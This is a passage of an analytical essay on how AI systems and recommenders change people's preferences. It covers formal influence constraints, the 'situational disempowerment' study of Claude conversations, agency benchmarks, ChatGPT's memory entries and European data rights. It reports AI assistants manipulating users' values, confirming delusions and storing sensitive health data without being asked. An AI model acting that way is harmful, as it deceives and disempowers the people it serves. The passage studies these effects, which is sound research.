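Here $s_t$ is the situation, $\gamma$ makes later conflict count for less, and $\varepsilon_{coh}$ is the tolerance. If each layer ranks the options, $D_{coh}$ could be the number of pairs on which the rankings differ. Suppose Tom's wants rank the app above rehearsal and rehearsal above sleep, while his values rank rehearsal first, then sleep, then the app. The rankings differ on two of the three pairs, so $D_{coh}$ is 2. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, three such evenings add up to 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42.

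The app can reduce this total by persuading Tom to care less about music. The colleague whose question made the lawyer realise she wanted to paint would have increased the lawyer's total. The constraint limits conflict regardless of which layer changes to reduce it, and people sometimes need conflict to change their lives.

#### Later regret

Let $D_{refl}$ measure how strongly the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather things had gone differently:

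$$D_{refl}(\tau;\theta_T)\leq\varepsilon_{refl}$$

Tom's app easily meets this requirement, because he judges it by the preferences it produced. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time, which would help if the period included some months before the app changed him.

#### Size and speed of influence

This constraint compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with their expected preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention. The gap at time $t$ is

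$$\Delta(t)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget $B$, and no single gap may exceed $\delta_{max}$. Suppose we score how much Tom values the orchestra out of 100, and his score would stay at 80 without the app. The table shows two ways the app might change it, with $B=60$ and $\delta_{max}=15$.

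| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Gap, steady decline | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | No |
| Gap, sudden drop | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 | Yes |

Kanwal and Tran introduce $\delta_{max}$ as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far the person has moved from the baseline. It therefore allows a drop of 12 points in one week and forbids a decline of 5 points a week. Limiting how much that distance grows each week would fix this.

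Comparing expected preferences can also miss influence. If a news feed had an equal chance of moving a moderate voter 30 points to the left or 30 points to the right, the voter's expected position would stay the same, so the gap would be zero. The dynamic-reward model's definition of influence compares the full range of probabilities, so it would include this change.

#### Accurate beliefs

The expected error in any belief that shapes the person's preferences must not grow:

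$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}(b_{t+1})]\leq\text{error}(b_t)$$

For forecasts, the error could be the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Someone who was 90% sure of rain on a dry day scores 0.81, and someone who was 60% sure scores 0.36. The constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. Tom's app could satisfy it by telling him only true things about how tiring rehearsals are.

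Kanwal and Tran's final constraint is that a system should preserve people's future options when it is unclear what they want. They do not give a formula for this constraint.

#### Who sets the limits, and who measures

Of the constraints with formulas, only the limit on influence clearly counts against Tom's app, and the result depends on $B$, $\delta_{max}$ and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave these and the other tolerances open, and describe them as partly moral choices. The company behind the app would probably prefer a generous budget. Tom could set his own, but he would choose a stricter one before using the app than after. A regulator could set a maximum for everyone, though a budget that allows a good music teacher's influence might also allow the app's. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for educational software, which seems sensible. They also acknowledge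 that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already heading towards harm, as in addiction.

The constraints also rely on quantities that nobody can observe directly. A system has to infer $\theta_t$ and $b_t$ from behaviour, feedback and language, which brings back every problem of inferring preferences from choices. The baseline is even harder to infer, because once Tom uses the app, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

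Experiments can estimate how much a chatbot influences people on average. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a control group with people whose chatbot tried to make their moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and found shifts that lasted 14 days. A company could run similar trials before releasing a product and publish the results. A few users might still change much more than the average.

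### Authenticity and recommendations

Brown divides authenticity into parts, and a person can have one without another. Volitional alignment means acting on desires one endorses on reflection, as in Frankfurt's test. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing enough about oneself to form suitable ones. An unhappy lawyer who knows that she wants to paint has self-understanding but lacks volitional alignment.

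Brown argues that recommenders harm volitional alignment by design, because they learn from signals, such as viewing time, that barely count as decisions. He notes that 78% of participants in the phone-limits experiment set binding limits on themselves, which he takes as evidence that people's use differs from what they endorse. But that figure doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the recommender rather than from boredom or messages from friends.

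Recommenders can also improve self-understanding. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man who has been with his wife since his early twenties and has rarely thought about his attraction to men. He notices that his feed has a lot of LGBTQ+ content, concludes that he behaves like other people who watch it, and starts to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist.

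The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that Hao and House treated the recommendations as a reason to ask themselves a question, much as they might have treated a friend's remark, and so didn't defer.

But the recommendations can also mislead. In Brown's example, Farah is a progressive Muslim whose feed keeps showing her content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, so she starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. The feed may have shown her this content only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown wants recommenders to explain what makes two users similar, because "Users like you watched this" wouldn't tell Farah whether the system had matched her to other users by behaviour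 or by address.

Improving one part of authenticity can damage the other. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she might never have found the one that made her think. Brown suggests that a service could tell users which group their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of the same content. This would preserve some chance of discovery, though asking users whether they want more might help create that desire.

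Brown's account explains part of what went wrong for Tom. While using the app, he misunderstood why it gave him the advice it did. Now that his friend has explained it, he both endorses the change and can explain it, so he seems to meet both of Brown's conditions. But Brown calls the account minimal and suggests that authenticity may also require commitment to one's projects over time. Tom's years in the orchestra might then matter to whether the change is his own.

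### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, and elsewhere have looked for similar problems in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use the term "situational disempowerment" for three problems, each of which comes in degrees:

1. The person has a false picture of the world.
2. The person's judgements about what is good or right don't reflect their own values.
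3. The person acts in ways that don't fit those values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could falsely convince her that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that jobs must come before nature. Or she could ask it to write her public comment, and the comment could fail to express that she values the forest.

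The definition doesn't treat all reliance as disempowerment. People who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS haven't lost anything that matters here, and deferring to a doctor is often reasonable. But the definition uses the person's values as the standard and doesn't test whether those values are their own. If the app changed Tom's deeper values as well as his judgements, his actions would match his values and he might not count as disempowered.

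#### What the researchers found

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the ratings mostly concern *potential* for disempowerment. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret.

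| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---:|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Of the three types, severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential of the other two types occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

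Users often sought the AI's judgment themselves. They asked whether their partner was manipulative, accepted its answer and came back for another. Some sent messages the AI had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Disempowerment was more likely when users treated the AI as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in distress.

#### Approval

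Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had above-average approval. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where their value judgements or actions had apparently gone against their values. The low ratings are unsurprising, since the researchers identified those cases partly by signs of regret. The high ratings are more worrying, because people who don't realise that an AI has misled them may reward it.

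Training on human ratings doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best. Selecting answers this way had little effect on how often they were disempowering. The reward model therefore offered little protection against such answers, but it didn't favor them either, although users apparently did.

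In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New models came out around then, but different users may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

#### The limits of single conversations

The researchers could see only one conversation at a time. If someone left her husband on Claude's advice and regretted it a month later, they wouldn't know unless she returned to the same conversation to say so. This makes the absence of distorted value judgements in the main sample hard to interpret. People whose values an AI had successfully changed would have no regrets to express, so the method is least likely to detect the kind of change that happened to Tom. Each of his evenings with the app might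 also look harmless on its own.

### Benchmarks of support for human agency

A benchmark can test how an AI assistant behaves without using anyone's private conversations. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to "willfully shape" one's future by acting in one's environment. The researchers tested 25 language models on six behaviours, with 500 simulated messages per behaviour. Another model scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

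| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Avoid value manipulation | Gives priority to an unusual value over a conventional benefit | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim in a long message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
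| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be a partner, adviser or similar | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |

More capable models don't automatically support human agency better. Anthropic's models had the best overall results of any developer but the worst for avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. Its Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. These models are now old, but the pattern is still informative.

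The test of value manipulation is narrower than its name suggests. To avoid political and religious disputes, the researchers gave simulated users odd values, such as caring a great deal about palindromes. An assistant lost points if it steered such a user towards more money instead. But a good friend might well ask someone whether they really wanted a job because its title was a palindrome. Tom's app could get a perfect score on this test because it agreed with almost everything he said.

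People also disagree about what supports agency. When the researchers asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with the people's average score was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

Each of these tests involves a single message. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses six-turn conversations and 809 metrics to cover a much wider range of effects on users. Ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the specified harm in only 53.1%. A majority of the experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

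A six-turn conversation can show whether an assistant gives way under pressure, but not what happens to a person over a year. A simulated user also has no real life that the conversation could change. Benchmarks can identify behaviour that seems likely to harm people's self-determination, but researchers have to study people to find out whether it does.

### Counting a person's options

Empowerment measures avoid judging anyone's values. They measure how much control a person has over what happens next. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) traces the idea to Klyubin and colleagues, who defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions $A$ could carry about its future state $S'$:

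$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of each action and $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If Tom can open four doors that lead to four different rooms, his empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If every door leads to the same room, it is zero.

An assistant could try to increase this number without knowing where Tom wants to go, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* shows why ignoring goals can cause trouble. Suppose someone secretly rearranges the rooms so that every label is wrong and the door marked "kitchen" leads to the garage. Each door still leads to a different room, so the measure stays at 2 bits, but Tom never reaches the room he wants.

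*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actions and future states while the assistant is helping. It depends on how the person actually behaves, and it can't exceed the variety in their actions. If Tom stays at home every evening without exception, his choice of how to spend the evening carries no information, so his effective empowerment in that respect is zero. A cellist who practised every evening without exception would get the same score, so the score doesn't explain what the app did to Tom.

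A version for language models is more practical. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to complete text that is easy to predict and leave the rest to the person. A word with a 95% probability carries about 0.07 bits of information, whereas one with a 5% probability carries 4.3. If the lawyer were writing her resignation letter, the assistant might fill in "Yours sincerely" but leave her to explain why she was going. That seems sensible, although predictable words can matter too. The assistant might add that she was grateful for ten wonderful years because people usually write something like that, whether or not she felt that way.

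Having more options can also make people less able to live as they want. A compulsive gambler who permanently closes his betting account gives up options, so simply counting them would show a loss of empowerment. If he closed it to stop himself gambling, an assistant that helped him reopen it would increase his options but undo his decision.

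## Correcting, forgetting and contesting a profile

A gambler who closes his betting account may still see betting videos in his feed, because the video service has its own profile of him. He then has to get that profile updated too. Services offer several ways to do this and European law adds more, but most work better on the data a company holds than on what its software has inferred from that data.

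### Ways to correct a profile

The man who stopped drinking, and whose assistant then booked his usual pub, could open the assistant's memory and delete the note about the pub. This is quick and precise, but it works only on notes he thinks to look for. If the assistant can also read his calendar, it may find forty evenings at the same pub and draw the same conclusion again.

He could wipe the memory and start afresh, much as TikTok lets people refresh their feeds. But a reset would also remove things he wanted to keep, such as a note about his nut allergy. The assistant would then have little other information about him, so the next few things he did would strongly influence his new profile.

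He could also tell the assistant in words that he has given up alcohol. One sentence can cover pubs, wine offers and whisky tastings, and it can include his reason, which a click can't. The assistant still has to work out whether he would mind a restaurant that serves wine. An instruction can also become outdated, like Illingworth's forgotten rule about peer-reviewed papers.

Some services let people keep separate profiles, so that a child's cartoons don't affect what the parents see. Some of the transgender people in the Facebook study similarly used separate accounts for different audiences. Separate profiles suit someone with two sides to their life, but they are less suited to a change such as giving up drinking, which affects both sides.

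### How quickly to forget

A system can also forget gradually, with no work from the user, by giving old behaviour less weight. If a click loses half its weight every $h$ days, its weight after $t$ days is

$$w(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

With a half-life of 90 days, a year-old click keeps $2^{-365/90}$, or about 6%, of its original weight.

The table compares three half-lives for a woman who watches one video a day. In the second and third columns, she switches overnight from horror to comedy. In the fourth, her nephew watches ten cartoons on her account in one evening. The last column shows how much weight a skiing video keeps after 300 days, when she might want to watch skiing again.

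| Half-life | Comedy has half the total weight after | Comedy has 90% after | Cartoons' share that night | Weight left on last winter's skiing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 days | 7 days | 23 days | 49% | Almost none |
| 90 days | 90 days | 299 days | 7% | 10% |
| 365 days | 365 days | 3.3 years | 2% | 57% |

A profile with a short half-life adapts to her new taste within days, but one evening with her nephew nearly dominates it, and it loses her interest in skiing every summer. A long half-life avoids both problems but keeps showing her horror for a year or more. A designer could shorten the half-life whenever behaviour changes sharply, but her nephew's visit would also trigger that.

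Decay is too slow for someone like Dawe. With a 90-day half-life, her searches about twins would still have had 85% of their weight three weeks later. Decay also doesn't help people who stop using the service. If the woman stayed away for a year, every click would fall to 6% of its earlier weight, so the proportions would stay the same and a recommender that works from them would show her the same mixture of films.

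### Why deletion can leave the inference behind

Suppose a service gives each user a horror score between 0 and 1, and each horror film they watch moves the score a tenth of the way towards 1. If a user starts at 0.2 and watches three horror films, her score rises to 0.28, then 0.35, then 0.42. If she then deletes those films from her viewing history, her score stays at 0.42 unless the service recalculates it without them.

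Her clicks may also have helped to train the model that serves everyone. Each one slightly adjusted the model's internal numbers, and deleting the click doesn't reverse the adjustment. To do that, the company would have to retrain the model or use an approximate method known as machine unlearning. One person's effect on such a model is usually tiny, though, so for most users the stored score matters more.

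A system can also make the same inference again from the data that remains after a deletion. If someone deletes her pregnancy searches but stays in a group for parents of twins, her data will still resemble that of people who are expecting.

In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) describe a way to turn a value such as privacy into instructions for engineers. Designers and the people affected first agree on what the value requires in a given setting, such as the ability to erase one's data, and then specify a feature that provides it. They stress that neither step follows by logic alone, so people can dispute both. Here, "erase" could cover the list of films, the score, or the score's effects on other software. They also argue that losing control over how one is represented injures dignity, which is a reason for erasure to cover the score, since it affects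 what the service shows her.

### Whether feed controls work

TikTok says the best way for people to shape their feeds is to "simply use and enjoy the app". It also offers keyword filters and a "Not Interested" button. The button worked well in the first cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues, but someone who wanted no cooking videos would still have seen nine or ten in every 200. Kaplan and colleagues think this may explain why some users say the button doesn't work, since a clear statistical reduction can still be smaller than people expected.

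When accounts went back to watching the topic, those that had used the button also relapsed less often, in 5 of 15 runs compared with 11 for those that had only skipped videos. This is mildly encouraging for someone who is giving up betting and has a lapse, although the test accounts went back to watching every video on the topic.

Even an effective control changes little if people don't use it. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which poor usability kept people from adopting such tools. The YouTube Shorts study found that people hardly ever updated their preferences unprompted.

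### What ChatGPT remembers

Users of chat assistants can usually read their profiles. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory. The data came from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested it from OpenAI and donated it. Each user had at least 100 conversations, and 65 users had at least one saved entry.

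The researchers searched the user's message for phrases such as "remember", "add to memory" and "forget" to find out who had started each entry. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own initiative, which OpenAI's policy allows when information might be useful later. A word search will miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share is probably a little above 4%. The search detected requests from only 25 people.

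| What the entries contained | Share of entries |
|---|---:|
| Personal data, such as names or details of work and social identity | 28% |
| Especially sensitive data, such as health or religion | 7% |
| A desire, intention, emotion, belief or other mental state | 52% |

For 35% of participants, ChatGPT's memories included health information, although OpenAI says ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asks. An AI model sorted the entries, and its agreement with human annotators on personal data was only 74%. The 28% figure for personal data also seems too low legally, because European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably covers every entry attached to someone's account.

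Among the entries about mental states, 73% recorded a desire. In one, the user wanted to make meaningful changes in his life, which a list of clicks could not have shown. But ChatGPT also recorded passing requests as lasting aims. When someone asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, it recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. When another user asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

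Most entries matched what people had written. An AI judge with access to each user's history rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total about 185 entries, or roughly three for each person who had any. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. The judge compared entries only with past conversations, so it could give its top rating to an entry that was two years out of date.

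In a separate comparison, an average of 70% of the words in an entry appeared in the same conversation or in notes saved during it. The figure rose to 84% when the researchers added earlier conversations and their notes. They suggest that old memories may influence new ones. If so, deleting a mistaken note could leave behind others that it helped to produce.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords a message before the assistant receives it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. This protects the user's privacy, and over 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to them. But the tool also removes the user's second-order preference, the wish to quit. An assistant that received only the general question would have no reason to avoid suggesting a cannabis café a month later.

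### Rights under European law

The German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment set out a right to informational self-determination and described essential safeguards, including duties to inform people, give them access to their data and delete those data. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, see that right, along with the German right to personality, as a foundation of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and gives people several rights against companies and public bodies that hold their data.

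| Right | What a person can require | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data and an account of how the company uses them | The company can refuse clearly unfounded or excessive requests |
| Rectification | Correction of wrong data and completion of incomplete data | The data must be inaccurate or incomplete |
| Erasure | Deletion, for instance of data the company no longer needs | The company can keep data it needs for legal claims |
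| Objection | An end to uses that rest on the company's own interests | The company can continue if it has compelling reasons, except in direct marketing |
| Automated decisions | In general, no decision with legal or similarly serious effects by software alone | Contracts, specific laws and explicit consent can permit such decisions |

The right to object to direct marketing would have been the most useful to someone in Dawe's position. If Facebook's targeted adverts count as direct marketing, the company would have had to stop using her data for them. That is more than someone needs if she only wants the pram adverts to stop. The rule on automated decisions would probably not have helped, because choosing an advert rarely has serious enough effects. That rule matters more to the borrower who learned to budget, because he could ask for a person to review a refusal.

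#### Whether the rights reach inferences

"Probably pregnant" is information about a person, so the GDPR's definition seems to cover it. But in 2014, under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the officials' legal analysis of their applications, and the court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis wasn't. One of its reasons was that an applicant can check a fact and have it corrected, but can't do this with a legal analysis.

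The same court was more generous in 2017 to Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that the examiner's comments were his personal data, because personal data can include opinions about a person. But it added that he couldn't use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers.

European data protection authorities say in their guidance that people can ask for correction or erasure of a profile or score as well as the data behind it. In one of their examples, though, a surgery's software puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. Even if he never becomes ill, the classification may still be statistically correct, so he can't show that it was false, although he can add a statement to his record.

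The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt concluded in 2019 that the law protects people much less against inferences than against the misuse of data they have provided. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would make companies justify important inferences in advance by showing that the data are relevant and the method reliable. However, in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling brings some inferences under the rules on automated decisions, though mostly where money or work is at stake.

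Greene and Shmueli suggest judging personalisation by "narrative accuracy", meaning how well the data and the recommendations fit a person's own story. The adverts that offended Rikke were inaccurate by this standard, even though the system had her age right. The standard suits a video service better than a bank, which can't rely on a borrower's story alone.

#### Proposed changes

None of these rights had changed by early December 2026, but changes are under negotiation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend several of them. National governments agreed on their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which final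 negotiations can begin.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information wouldn't always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. That could have excluded some profiles from every right in the table. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected the change.

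Companies could also find it easier to refuse access requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposals to past cases. In one case, drivers for Uber and Ola used access requests to learn how the companies' software affected their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered the companies to disclose specified data. Under the proposals, a company could argue that a driver who requests data as evidence for an employment dispute is misusing the right of access. A company might make the same argument against people who request their data to donate it to researchers, as the participants in the ChatGPT study did.

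The EU's data protection authorities accept that some people abuse the right. But in a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) say that using it for purposes other than data protection shouldn't count towards abuse.

The campaign group EDRi (2026) says the proposal would turn a ban on automated decisions with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Turki describes four drivers who challenged Uber after its software flagged them for fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. In three of the cases, the court found that Uber hadn't shown any meaningful human involvement. According to the trade union study, Uber would have had a stronger defence under the new wording. This is a forecast by an institute that represents workers' interests, and courts might read the wording more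 strictly. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

### Classifications that expire

Rectification doesn't help people whose records are correct. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2026) discusses people who committed a crime, served their sentence and have since changed. Readers easily take an accurate record of what someone said in 2008 to mean that the person believes it today. A model built from long records can likewise become less reliable about what someone is like now, even as it becomes more accurate about their past.

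They propose a "right to remain unfinished", which would stop any record or profile from becoming the last word on a person. Four narrower rights support it:

1. Older records ordinarily carry less weight, and an institution that still relies on one has to explain why.
2. People can ask for a new assessment even if the old one was correct when someone made it.
3. Inferences such as "high risk" last only for a set period and then need reassessment.
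4. After a certain time, specified decisions can't use a record at all, although an archive may keep it.

An expiry date forces a fresh look at the case, which a gradually decaying weight does not. Fenwick and colleagues argue that expiry is easier to impose on software than on people. Nobody can make a judge stop weighing what she remembers, but engineers can build a system in which a classification "expires unless it is deliberately regenerated".

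However, if the software gives the same conviction the same weight, it will replace an expired label with an identical one. Fenwick and colleagues therefore want reassessments to consider later conduct, but the label may have affected the evidence of that conduct. Suppose two men on parole each break a minor rule once a month. Officers watch the one labelled "high risk" more closely and notice 30% of his breaches, compared with 10% of the other's. After a year, his file contains 3.6 breaches on average and the other's 1.2, though they behaved identically. A reassessment would have to allow for how closely officers had watched each man.

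Safety is the most obvious reason to keep using old records. Fenwick and colleagues accept that a record may stay relevant for longer when it helps protect vulnerable people, and that a recent pattern of serious offences matters. They offer no general formula for how long a record should count. A school and a mobile phone company could reasonably apply different periods to the same conviction, but legislators would have to set those periods.

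Accuracy can also be a reason to keep a record. Suppose that 4% of job applicants with a 15-year-old theft conviction would steal from an employer, compared with 3% of other applicants. A model that used the conviction would predict theft slightly better. But an employer who rejected everyone with such a conviction would turn away 96 people who wouldn't steal for every four who would. A more accurate model wouldn't settle whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on what a theft would cost and what the rejected applicants would lose.

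The claim of accountability is harder to satisfy by deleting records. Victims may want a record of what happened to them, and police may need old cases to recognise a pattern. Records can also protect the people they describe. The Uber drivers, for example, needed the company's data to challenge its decisions. This is why Fenwick and colleagues distinguish between keeping a record and using it. A court could keep an expired risk score as evidence of how the system had treated someone, but a parole board could no longer consult it. This rule would be hard to enforce once other organisations had copied the record into their own databases.

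Video services and shops have a weaker case for keeping old classifications, because few other people rely on those classifications. Expiry dates would suit labels such as "new parent" or "looking for work", which stop being true even if the user never corrects them. Expiry dates wouldn't have helped Dawe much, because a "pregnant" label could reasonably last until the due date and she needed Facebook to drop it at once.

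## Combining the disciplines

Choosing an expiry date for a label such as "looking for work" takes more than one kind of expertise. Economists know how long people usually search, and lawyers know who may keep the label and for what purpose. Someone still has to decide whether a person who has stopped applying but hasn't given up hope counts as looking. Each field built its definitions for its own questions, and none covers the whole process from inferring a preference to correcting a profile. The table simplifies each field's usual definitions, since people within a field also disagree.

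| Field | Preference | Identity | Self-determination | Can measure | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | A ranking that summarises choices | Usually just whoever is choosing | Freedom to choose among available options | Purchases, prices, choices in experiments | Reasons and endorsement |
| Philosophy | A desire or comparative judgement, endorsed or not | Numerical or narrative identity | Living by values that are one's own | Little directly; imagined cases test definitions | How often real people fit the definition |
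| Psychology | A mental state of liking or favouring | A person's sense of who they are | Acting with a sense of volition | Answers, ratings, behaviour over time | Whether that sense is warranted |
| Law | Consent, or another outward sign of what someone wants | The person who holds rights and debts | In German law, authority over one's data | Documents and conduct | Much that people never express |
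| Social studies of technology | Something people form through tools, institutions and each other | A position people negotiate with others | A say in how technology develops | Observations, interviews, histories | Predictions about one user |
| Computer science | A score or ranking inferred from data | An account or a list of numbers | Control over settings, or a range of reachable outcomes | Clicks, ratings, other logged behaviour | Why people acted, and their lives offline |

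Some of these meanings conflict. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no firm view beforehand. A psychologist would say that the choice caused a change in a mental state. An economist who defines a preference as a summary of choices can't say this, because the choice is already part of the preference.

The difference matters when a company announces that its feed hasn't changed its users' preferences. If users click on the same things as last year, the claim is true in the economist's sense, but it could be false in the psychologist's sense because they may have come to dislike what they click on.

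Not all computer scientists agree with the economists. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a paper on software for collective decisions, treats preferences as mental states that nobody can measure directly, and adds that people may misreport them to influence the result.

### From a concept to a measure

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends a method that social scientists use for things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers define the concept, choose an observable proxy for it, and test whether the proxy tracks the concept. Each step involves assumptions that can fail. For example, the UK's Universal Credit system measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little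 benefit.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue for defining what is to be measured separately from designing the questionnaires, classifiers and scoring rules. Users and policymakers can then debate what a system should measure without having to understand its software.

#### "The user has changed their mind"

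Suppose an online supermarket keeps suggesting beef to the man who stopped buying it. The supermarket might count him as having changed his mind if he used to want beef and now would rather not have it, at the same price and with the same people to feed. This definition excludes forgetting and price rises but includes his worry about his heart and his moral objection, since either is a reason to stop suggesting beef. A researcher studying moral values would exclude the worry about his heart, and a regulator concerned about manipulation would also want to know what had caused the change.

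As a proxy for a change of mind, the supermarket could use four weekly orders in a row that contain other food but no beef, while beef is in stock at its usual price. This assumes that he hasn't started buying beef from a butcher. The supermarket would also need to check how many people skip beef for other reasons. Suppose that 2% of regular buyers change their minds in a given month and the proxy catches 90% of them, but 10% of the others also go four weeks without beef. Out of 1,000 customers, the proxy would flag 18 who had changed their minds and 98 who hadn't, so only about 16% of those flagged would have changed their minds. The supermarket could wait longer before acting, or ask those 116 people whether they had changed their minds.

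The answers need testing too. Jacobs and Wallach define test–retest reliability as how similar repeated measurements are, *assuming that the concept hasn't changed*. That assumption is a problem when change is what we want to measure. If a customer prefers beef to lentils in January and lentils to beef in July, either the question is unreliable or the customer has changed.

One way round this is to ask twice within an hour, when few people will have changed their minds, and again six months later. Let $d$ be the share of people whose answers differ within the hour, $D$ the share whose answers differ after six months, and $c$ the share who have really changed their minds. People who haven't changed give different answers with probability $d$. People who have changed give different answers unless an error hides the change, so their probability is $1-d$. Therefore

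$$D=(1-c)d+c(1-d),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{D-d}{1-2d}$$

If 10% of answers differ within the hour and 25% after six months, $c$ is 0.15/0.8, or about 19%. This estimate assumes that everyone is equally prone to random error and that people don't repeat an answer they remember. It also shows only how many people changed, while the supermarket needs to know which ones.

Reliability isn't enough, because a measure can be consistently wrong. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of validity, which the supermarket could check like this:

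| Kind of validity | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole definition, including people who now buy beef only for their families? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures, such as a careful interview? |
| Discriminant | Is it partly measuring something else, such as school holidays? |
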